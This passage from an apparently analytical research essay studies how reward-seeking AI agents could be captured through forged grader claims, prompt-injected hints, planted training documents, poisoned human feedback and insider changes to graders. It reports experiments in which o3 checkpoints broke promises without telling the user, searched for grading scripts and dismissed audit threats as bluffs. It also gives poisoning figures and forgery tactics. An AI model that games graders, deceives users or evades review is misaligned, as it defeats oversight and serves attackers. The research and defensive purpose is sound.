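If honest work yields a reward of 0.55, this threshold is about 0.69. If it yields 0.95, the agent might hold out until it is 95% sure. Agents that seek to reach a goal or to predict their observations also use the box. Ring and Orseau argue that only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it can learn nothing from observations it has written itself.

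They then let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-seeking agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive with its code intact. The reward-seeking agent already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if its code is altered. Nobody could bribe such an agent with more reward, but someone able to delete it could coerce it by threatening to do so.

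*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the agent with the box cannot learn from its observations that it has missed the point of the reward, as a human reader may feel it has. Suppose an owner sends a robot a high reward whenever the kitchen is clean. The robot may conclude that the owner wants a clean kitchen, or that the owner wants the reward to be sent. Every reward it has received fits both ideas. If it sends itself a reward while the kitchen is dirty, it observes a high reward, as the second idea predicts. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the second idea, so an advanced agent would have a reason to take over sending its own reward. The argument concerns an idealised agent and depends on several assumptions, but it helps to explain how an agent could come to want the signal more than what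 the signal was supposed to represent, in which case it has no reason to care who sends the signal.

### When someone else does the corrupting

In these models the agent usually corrupts its own reward, by stepping into the shower, rewriting its reward function or programming the box. Capture involves a third party, which changes some of the conclusions.

The 2017 model already allows for a third party, because its corruption function does not specify who caused the distortion. Everitt and colleagues also mention deceived supervisors and hijacked channels. But the function is fixed for each state, whereas a captor can watch what the agent does and adjust the reward in response. Unlike a robot stuck in the shower, which is useless to everyone, a captured robot goes on working for somebody.

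Designs that remove the agent's motive to tamper with its reward don't remove the captor's motive. Suppose a thief gets into the rocks-and-diamonds grid and resets the reward function to reward rocks. The version of the agent that has no incentive to prevent changes will accept this one too. The version that protects its current function would resist the thief, but it would also resist its owner. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it, and capture makes that choice considerably harder.

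An agent that works out what its reward function would have become under a harmless policy is protected only from its own influence on that function. If the thief would have broken in anyway, the agent's imagined history includes his change. The agent that learns the user's intentions does better, at least in principle, because it can treat feedback differently depending on who gives it. Everitt and colleagues say it would ignore a data source it knows is untrustworthy. To do so, it needs a model of how feedback relates to what the user wants. The designers have to supply that model because the agent never observes the user's true preferences and so can't learn the model from data. If the model is wrong, the agent may trust a forger or ignore its owner.

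Rewarding an agent for its beliefs has a similar weakness. Such an agent has no reason to deceive itself, but others can still deceive it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone with a reasonable goal, drying his hair, who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that systems should keep agents from gaining control of their reward, because agents can manipulate how it is measured. This is not enough against a human captor, because an employee with access to the scores could still change them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would hold back an ever more capable agent, so they try to remove its motive to tamper. Nobody can redesign a human captor's motives, but these security measures may well stop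 a person even if they would not stop a vastly capable AI.

Some work considers outsiders directly. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes AI assistants that learn their goals from people and have reasons to manipulate one another's reward functions to change how the others behave. For example, one person's assistant could mislead a colleague's assistant about what the colleague wants, so that the second assistant leaves a shared resource free. The manipulated assistant would have no part in the scheme and might be worse off.

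### Why an agent would check an offer

An agent can get the reward it wants by tampering with its reward signal, but not by acting on a forged offer. If it wants the reward used in training and acts on a notice that falsely claims to come from the graders, it would lose the reward it could have earned by honest work. It therefore has its own reason to check offers and reject forgeries. Its developers would normally welcome this, since an agent that is hard to fool is also harder for someone else to take control of.

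How much a check is worth depends on how likely the agent would be to make a mistake without one. As in the switching threshold, $h$, $w$ and $l$ are the rewards for honest work, an honoured offer and a broken one, and $p$ is the agent's credence. Below the credence at which it would switch, it refuses by default, and a perfect check helps only if the offer is genuine. Above that point it accepts by default, and the check helps only if the offer is false. The most reward it should give up for a check is therefore

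$$V = \begin{cases} p\,(w - h) & \text{if it would otherwise refuse} \\ (1-p)\,(h - l) & \text{if it would otherwise accept} \end{cases}$$

On the moderate task, where honest work earns a reward of 0.55, a check at a credence of 0.5 is worth 0.225, or about two fifths of the agent's ordinary reward. At a credence of 0.95, it is worth only 0.0225. For the small extra request, where the agent loses very little if the offer is broken, a check at a credence of 0.5 is worth only 0.025. A forger could therefore avoid scrutiny either by being very convincing or by asking for very little. For example, an agent asked to add a single line of code would risk little by agreeing and gain little by investigating, though that line may be all the forger wants.

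Checking whether an offer of reward is real also takes effort. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a related problem for schemers, which seek reward as a means to power and have to keep judging whether an apparent chance to escape is genuine. He thinks this could take a lot of effort, especially if humans set traps and put the AI under time pressure. A reward-seeker faces a similar problem if real offers are rare and false ones are common. If most of its reasoning is cached, it may not check where a claim came from.

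An agent often has no direct way to check a claim about its reward. A language model in a sandbox doesn't see the data buffer, the training code or its own score. If it finds a forged file stating that the graders now reward tidy code, it can look for inconsistencies and compare the file with what it learned about graders in earlier training, but it can't confirm the claim directly. If the file is still its best evidence, tidying the code has the highest expected reward, so the agent may be reasoning well even though it is acting on a forgery.

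An agent that wants to check whether an offer of reward is real might search for the grader. Højmark and colleagues list searching for hidden grading scripts among the behavioural signs of reward-seeking. Developers who want their agent to authenticate offers have to give it a way to do so without access to the scores, because an agent with that access could tamper with them.

Some agents have no reason to check whether a reward is genuine. An agent may want only a high entry in the log, even an altered one, or a high score from anyone, even a stranger. An agent that wants the number used in training would accept genuine reward from a thief who controls the buffer. Authentication protects only against counterfeit reward, and only if the agent cares whether its reward is genuine. An agent that also wants to know whether the reward comes from its legitimate overseer has a motive other than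 reward.

### Honest tests and disbelief

Suspicion that protects an agent from forgers can also make it reject true offers. This is a problem for honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training, which a reward-seeker should in theory accept. Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that the AI won't trust the offer, because it can't know that the developers won't stop it as soon as it does something undesirable and train against what they saw.

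Such doubts are reasonable because the developers may have tested the AI with fake opportunities before, and a real one would look much the same. Højmark and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they designed their study. They expected models to disbelieve implausible claims about graders in a prompt, or to treat them as a test, so they changed the models' beliefs through further training instead.

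This makes a refusal hard to interpret. The AI may not want reward, or it may want reward but doubt the offer. It may also believe the offer but refuse because it wants to be deployed and knows that accepting would count against it. The developers learn much more from an acceptance. Redwood Research warns that the developers could lose even this evidence if they respond by training the AI not to accept, because it might learn only to disbelieve honest tests.

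A captor who really controls the reward also has trouble convincing the agent of it. Suppose an insider can write to the data buffer and tells the agent so. The agent might think he is lying, or that its developers are testing whether it accepts bribes, in which case accepting would probably earn it a low score. A thief with Byrnes's reward button could prove his control by pressing it once. The insider could raise a language model's scores during training, but the model would not experience this as a promise kept. He may therefore find it easier to make no offer and use altered scores to train the habits he wants.

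Redwood Research suggests that developers could make honest tests more credible by building a reputation for honesty or by training the AI to believe them, though it cautions that neither might work. An AI trained to be credulous might also believe a captor's offers. A reputation for honesty is safer, as long as the agent can tell its developers' messages from imitations. If it can't, a good enough forger can exploit the developers' reputation.

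## Experiments on whether models follow whoever they believe grades them

When a grader rewards good work, a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it is trying to please the grader. In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compared their behaviour. This is a fairly direct test of premise 1, that the agent chooses the action it expects to earn the most reward.

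### Why a single belief is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher trains a model to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to for-loops, which build the list one item at a time. The model then starts writing comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred from the grader's preference that users probably like comprehensions, and be writing them for the users. Or the training may simply have made it more likely to think of comprehensions.

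Højmark and colleagues had this problem, which they call belief transfer, in their early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model began to write comprehensions, and in its reasoning it explained that the leadership cared deeply about complying with EU law. Its code changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the new belief was about, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the change whom the model was trying to please.

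The experiment trains two copies of a model on opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. A model that serves users has no reason to write in the style the grader rewards, because it has learned that users prefer the other style. Both copies also read about the two styles equally often, so familiarity with a style can't explain a difference between them.

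The beliefs come from synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on invented documents that treat a claim as true. A language model is given a description of a world where the claim is true and writes documents from that world, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Each belief takes about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then just imitate what it had read. Højmark and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues used the technique similarly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they taught a model what reward models prefer and the model then behaved accordingly.

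A model that noticed that its beliefs were planted might change its behaviour to suit the test. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one, from a model that wondered whether its knowledge of the grader might be "a red herring". Their search could find only doubts that the models expressed in words.

### Computing the gap

The measure is the difference between the two copies. If $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party, then

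$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often $f$ appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers its opposite. $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ is how often $f$ appears in the work of the copy with the reverse beliefs.

For example, suppose the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 80 of 100 programs, and the other copy uses them in 30. The gap is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the other party had more influence. The gap would be zero if the model ignored both parties or gave them equal weight. The gap therefore measures the grader's influence relative to one particular rival, not its overall influence.

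Percentages also have a ceiling. A model that already uses double quotation marks 97% of the time can increase its use by only three points, however much it wants to please. For averages across tasks, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates above. They first adjust the rates slightly so that 0% and 100% don't give infinite values. Without that adjustment, the example gives $\ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.3/0.7) = 1.386 + 0.847 = 2.233$. The odds of a comprehension are then about 9.3 times as high in one copy as in the other.

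The experiment compared four parties: an OpenAI code grader, the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. The three features were whether code uses comprehensions or loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it catches errors or stops at the first one. None of these choices makes a program more correct. Testing all six pairs of parties on each feature in both directions required 36 finetuned copies of each model.

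### Models trained to please a known party

To check the measure on models with known preferences, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. For each version, they gave gpt-oss-120b tasks with documents in which the parties disagreed, and told it to side with the chosen party. They kept the attempts in which it did so, had its reasoning rewritten so that the preference appeared to be its own, and trained on the result.

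On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three models. With comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The measure also mostly worked on three other kinds of coding test, but on those the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader and training moved it towards users on every test. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the measure is more reliable for showing changes in a model than for ranking parties when the gap is close to zero.

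The three models also received relatively little training, so their loyalties may be shallow. Recovering these loyalties doesn't prove that the measure would find a motive formed over a long run of reinforcement learning.

### The change during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues next applied the measure to four checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from the reinforcement learning run that built o3's capabilities. None had received safety training. They tested 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, 144 models in total, on 14 coding evaluations. Ten were coding versions of alignment tests, in which a model might have to decide whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor. Only the style of the code counted towards the gap. They included the alignment tests because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about what is being graded.

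Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Given the data, the probability of growth was 1.000 to three decimal places for all three. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The grader's advantage clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that its advantage over users had grown was only 0.17.

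Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often while they worked, which could have enlarged the gap without any change in motive. On the ten alignment tasks, among the responses with the longest reasoning, about 1% from the earliest checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims, compared with 11% from the latest. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the claims correctly, and the grader's advantage still grew. But this is a weak check, because it left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses on each of those ten tasks. They also propose testing whether later checkpoints simply associate graders more closely with code, using cases where the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet run this test.

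When the checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always cited the grader's preferences and hardly ever anyone else's, though they could usually state the other parties' preferences when asked. In many cases, then, the model may never have considered its developer's wishes, rather than weighing and overriding them. This would serve a captor just as well, since loyalty to the developer can't prevent capture if the model doesn't consider it.

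### Honesty that depends on the grader

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In *Broken Promises Coding*, an agent can't finish its task without a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The agent can keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The percentages below show how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts. The log-odds are calculated from these rounded percentages.

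| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

In one attempt, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but reasoned that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

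The late checkpoint had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, whose rate fell to 9% once it believed that honesty was rewarded, even though it had also learned that its developer's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

After the finetuning, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to the model. This may also explain some of the late checkpoint's fall to 9%, but not the 78-point difference between its two copies, since both copies' documents discussed honesty.

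In this case the new belief improved the model's behaviour, but the same dependence could let a captor switch off a behaviour that the developer relies on. For example, an agent that reports security problems because it expects reward might stop if it came to believe its grader penalised such reports.

In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The result was similar, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

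### Models trained to cheat

If the measure captures reward-seeking, it should be higher in models that have learned to cheat their graders. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one made from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had rewarded them for passing tests on coding tasks without checking how they passed, and both had learned to edit the test files.

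On the short Python tasks, the gpt-oss-120b cheater's gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheater and 2 for the original. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so both models seem to have learned something broader than that.

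Højmark and colleagues used the same documents for every model, so the ones given to Kimi described OpenAI's grader and leadership, although another company made Kimi. Of the finetuning experiments, this comes closest to showing a model following another company's grader. The effect was fairly small, and it is hard to interpret because Kimi may not have distinguished OpenAI's graders from its own.

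### What an experiment on capture would add

The grader in the finetuning experiments belonged to the models' own developer, except with Kimi. No document described a rival who had taken control of the scores, and nobody offered the models anything. The results are therefore evidence about premise 1, but they don't show how the models would respond to a reward they knew came from an outsider.

An offer is also harder to believe than the claims in the documents. The finetuning taught the models the grader's preferences as background facts. In terms of the switching threshold, this probably pushed their credence close to 1, whereas a model would probably give a stranger's offer much less credence at first. Experimenters could study this by teaching one copy of a model that a rival now controls its scores and another copy that the rival only claims to control them, then asking both to do the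 same favour for the rival.

Finetuning is also not a very realistic way for a captor to change an agent's beliefs, because anyone who can finetune a model could train in the behaviour they want directly. A captor without that access would need to get documents into the training data or persuade the agent through something it reads while working.

The study was also limited to a single training run, and most of its tasks were short and simple. Its measure compares only the parties that the experimenters choose, so it would not show whether another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, was stronger than the grader.

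### Claims about graders in the prompt

Claims about grading that appear in an agent's context are closer to counterfeit reward, because making them requires no access to the agent's weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late o3 checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decided that it should please the grader and answered 4. In another example, a model found a grading script in its sandbox and added unrelated code because the script checked for it.

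Højmark and colleagues selected these examples by hand, but they also tested such claims systematically. They gave models short Python tasks along with a statement that the grader wanted one style and that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. They put the statement in the system message, the developer message (written by whoever builds an application on the model), or the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to give the system message the most authority and the user's message the least. They also had to tell the models to think carefully about each party's preferences, because otherwise the models often ignored the statement and just wrote the code.

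Two o3 checkpoints, one early and one late, favoured the grader wherever the statement appeared. The effect was largest when it was in the user's message, where the late checkpoint had a gap of 69 points against users and 48 against the leadership. This is worrying because the user's message is the easiest part of the prompt for an outsider to write. The later gpt-5.5, which had received safety training, clearly favoured the grader when the statement was in the developer message, but by only 17 points against users and 5 against the leadership when it was in the user's message. Højmark and colleagues think gpt-5.5's training to rank instructions by their source might explain this, though they haven't tested it. If they are right, this kind of training offers some protection against a forger who can write only as a user.

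Some models treated the statement as a trap. In one response, gpt-5.5 wondered if the statement was testing whether it would put its grade before OpenAI. In another case, the late o3 checkpoint noted that it needed double quotation marks for a good score but used single ones because it suspected that the real test was whether it would side with OpenAI. Cases this clear were rare among the o3 checkpoints but much more common in gpt-5.5 when the statement was in the user's message.

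Adding a short label, "subtle_bug", to the user's message could make a model think about the real purpose of a task. When the statement was also in the user's message, gpt-5.5's gaps in favour of the grader fell from 19 and 40 points without the label to −9 and −5 with it. Suspicion can therefore protect a model from a forged claim, but a suspicious model isn't necessarily loyal. A model that sides with OpenAI because it thinks the hidden test rewards this is still trying to please a grader, and it might follow a forger whose claim looked less like a test.

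Højmark and colleagues concluded that researchers can use claims in the prompt to detect reward-seeking, but not to reliably tell which of two models has more of it. With such claims, the late o3 checkpoint did not consistently favour the grader more than the early one did, although it had after finetuning. The late checkpoint also spent more of its reasoning on what the test was about and was somewhat worse at following instructions in general.

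Some models look for information about their grader without being prompted. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts in which they could run commands. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b cheater did something similar in an ordinary chat. When asked a simple question about which coding style users prefer, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases and tried to consult a code repository, the web or another source it couldn't reach. In such cases, a forger might only need to leave a false grading file where the agent is likely to look.

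### A toy environment for reward hints

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tests how models respond to claims about reward in the prompt, in a much simpler setting. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to the instructions. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3 did.

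The models appear to have responded to what the hint meant, not just to how conspicuous it was. Over training, they became more likely to follow the hint when it called the number a "score" or "grade", but not when it called it a "cost" or "loss", where lower is better. The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding it in its reasoning.

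Warnings did not completely stop the late checkpoint from following the hint. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. It also did so when the prompt said that an audit was almost certain, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff because there were too many responses for people to read.

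The hint and the threat were both unverified text in the same prompt, but the model sometimes acted on the promise of reward and dismissed the threat. A captor could benefit from this. However, the post warns against assuming that a model accepts such statements as true. The late checkpoint considered almost every possible interpretation, so the results may reflect the one it tends to settle on rather than a firm belief.

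One commenter on the post argued that the model probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for such a trivial gain. Someone who had worked on the post replied that the model's motive is impossible to identify, because a model with a long-term goal might correctly expect that nobody would retrain it heavily over one bad answer, so it would have little to lose.

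The released o3's lower rate suggests that safety training helps, though the rate may be lower partly because the model has learned to recognise tests. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes earlier work in which further capabilities training led safety-trained models to reason more about reward again, though the researchers had not studied this in depth. If the effect is general, a developer would have to repeat its tests for reward-seeking after each new round of reinforcement learning.

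### Awareness that models do not express

A model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them in its chain of thought. Anthropic has looked for such beliefs in its models' internal activity and published the results in the system cards that accompany them. Højmark and colleagues summarise two of these cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

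Anthropic applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. Both this distinction and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders became stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

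Højmark and colleagues point out that these findings are about awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking. A model could know a lot about its grader and still care more about the user. But the findings suggest that a developer who reads only an agent's chain of thought might miss cases where the agent acts on a false belief about reward.

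## Outside attackers and insiders

Employees of the developer can often redirect a reward-seeking agent by changing its scores directly. Outsiders usually can't do this, so most of their options involve changing what the agent believes about its scores, either while it works or during its training.

### Text that claims to speak for the grader

Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and comments in shared code. Suppose the agent repairing the calendar program opens a discussion thread where someone claims that the graders give full marks only to patches that also send error reports to an outside address. The poster can't affect the score, so the reward he offers is counterfeit, and writing the post took him almost no effort.

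The agent might believe him because it can't see its real grader, and the post may be the most specific information about grading that it can find. Some agents also look for such information. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a task's hidden tests.

But a stranger's post has no visible connection to the developer, and some models already give less weight to claims about grading in a user's message. The post also affects only the agents that read it, usually for only one session, so the outsider has to reach them again in the next session.

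### False public documents

An outsider could have a more lasting effect by publishing documents that describe a false grading rule and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. By the time the model acted on it, the false rule would be background information with no visible source to distrust.

Højmark and colleagues needed about 4,600 invented documents to plant each belief about graders. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue. The number of documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If beliefs about graders worked the same way, a few thousand documents might be enough to plant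 one even in a very large model.

There are reasons to doubt this. A backdoor's cue can be so rare that nothing else in the training data contradicts it, whereas a claim about graders competes with all the other text about graders in that data. In early trials by Højmark and colleagues, models could repeat a planted claim when asked but often didn't use it in their work, so the researchers made the claims more prominent by leaving out the ordinary text that the standard recipe mixes in. An outsider's documents, by contrast, would be a tiny part of the training data. Reinforcement learning would follow, and it would tend to correct the false claim if acting on it lowered the model's scores. It would not correct a claim about situations that training never covers, such as how a bank grades the agents it uses.

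### Corrupted feedback

Outsiders can issue a little genuine reward if a developer trains on feedback from users or hires raters it knows little about. They can change what the model learns by rating answers dishonestly, which is called feedback poisoning. This can work whether or not the model seeks reward.

Dishonest ratings take effect through the reward model, which learns to score the answer a rater chose above the one he rejected. If $r(x, y)$ is the score that it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, training reduces the loss

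$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Each comparison shifts the two scores with a strength of $1 - \sigma(m)$, so it has the most effect when the reward model ranks the answers differently from the rater. Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer 2 points above a harmful one. Another comparison by an honest rater widens that gap with a strength of 0.12, while one by a dishonest rater who picks the harmful answer narrows it with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

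Honest raters would outvote a lone attacker on ordinary prompts. The attacker can avoid this by including a rare word in his prompts, so that nearly every comparison containing the word is his. The reward model can then learn to score harmful answers higher when the word is present and safe answers higher when it isn't.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested this on versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls theirs the first poisoning attack to exploit human feedback in this way. Rando and Tramèr corrupted part of a public set of human comparisons. Reward models trained on the uncorrupted set ranked the safe answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered this to 44% when the secret word was present,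 and corrupting 4% lowered it to about 30%. Without the word, accuracy stayed the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

The language model was harder to poison than the reward model. An attacker rates the answers that train the reward model, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores new answers that the attacker hasn't rated. Rando and Tramèr generally had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to appear in the final language model. Corrupting 3% was enough if they targeted only prompts about one topic or trained for two passes instead of one, but the backdoor was then narrower or weaker. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning.

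The more recent *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with less access, an ordinary user who can only write prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers. Because he can't write the answers himself, he has to prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false one, then approve it when it does. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings used to train a 7-billion-parameter model were malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the model's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, and its rate for false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%.

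Results were much weaker on open questions. The model went back to its earlier answers about the animal and the news, and in a preliminary trial where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave false content only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the flaw the attacker wanted appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already does is easier than overturning what it knows.

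They simulated the user's feedback rather than attacking a live product, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. They call the effect comparable under another common training method, but their figures for it are far lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

These two studies disagree about how well honest feedback protects a model. Rando and Tramèr found that two training passes with 3% of the data poisoned had less effect than one pass with 5% poisoned, and inferred that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious ratings mattered most. In their financial news test, an attack with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones still succeeded 73% of the time. They suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings concern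 other subjects and barely counteract them. Rando and Tramèr's second pass repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding more malicious examples. If Hillel and colleagues are right, a developer can't rely on collecting more feedback to dilute an attack.

### Installing a behaviour and using a motive

An attacker who poisons a model's training has to decide what he wants before the training finishes. If he trains the model to write insecure code and later wants a company's customer list, he usually has to start again and wait for another training run. Someone who captures a reward-seeking agent can ask for insecure code today and the customer list tomorrow, because the agent already seeks reward. But he has to keep supplying reward or believable claims about it, whereas a poisoned model goes on misbehaving without him.

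This difference is smaller for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests on subjects that the poisoned comparisons had never covered, so anyone who knew the secret word could choose a new target each time. But somebody still had to plant it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data can also plant backdoors when the reward comes from checkable tasks. With a reward-seeker, the developer's own training may already have done all the preparation a captor needs.

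False documents about graders resemble both methods. They corrupt the training data, as poisoning does, but the belief they install changes the model's behavior only if the model cares what its grader rewards.

Poisoned feedback might also affect a reward-seeker more broadly than an ordinary model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that corrupted preferences affect a trained model indirectly, in ways that attackers find hard to predict. But Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to learn from very few examples, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward and can then work out how to act. A few dishonest ratings in favour of one supplier's software might convince such a model that its graders like the supplier, and it could then favour that supplier in purchasing advice too. To test this, researchers would have to poison a reward-seeking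 model and an ordinary one with the same ratings, which neither Rando and Tramèr nor Hillel and colleagues did.

### What insiders can offer

An insider's access can let him deliver the reward he offers. An agent that checks a stranger's claim about grading may find it false, but if an engineer has changed the grader, checking will make his offer more convincing. How much an insider can offer depends on his job.

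| Insider | What he controls | What he can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rater | His own comparisons | A better rating on the few answers he sees |
| Task author | The graders for his tasks | Full marks on those tasks |
| Author of the agent's instructions | Descriptions of the reward | Nothing real, but his claims appear where the agent is most likely to trust them |
| Training engineer | Stored scores and training code | Any score the system accepts, on any attempt in the run |
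| Executive | Orders to the others | Any of these, as long as the staff obey |

An insider's changes are also hard to tell from ordinary work, because developers often revise graders and a new rule that favours one person's projects may look like one more revision. He doesn't have to tell the agent about the rule, because a reward-seeker may work out what now scores well after a short period of training under it.

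An engineer who uses the reward signal to capture an agent faces some limits. The engineer can reward only work that someone scores, and an agent may work for customers for months without contributing to any training run. Colleagues may notice an odd scoring rule. The agent may also report the engineer if that earns it reward, since it has no more reason to protect an engineer than another copy of itself.

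Rewarding such reports could help a good deal. If reporting the offer earns a score of 0.9, the switching threshold on the moderate task rises from 0.50 to about 0.89. An insider who also controls the scores for reports can remove this protection by setting them to 0, but a task author probably can't.

### Reward-seeking workforces and secretly loyal AIs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One danger it describes is a workforce of AIs with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their institution but really serve someone else. Reward-seeking AIs have no such loyalty, but a plotter who controlled their reward could use them for much the same purpose.

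Secret loyalties take more preparation than capturing reward-seeking AIs. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes somebody inserting these loyalties during development. He has to choose whom the AIs will serve, train the loyalty into them and keep it hidden during the developer's tests. Ordinary training might produce a reward-seeking workforce without anyone intending it. A plotter would then need to control the reward only when he wanted to use the workforce, but he would be relying on a motive he hadn't created and might have misjudged.

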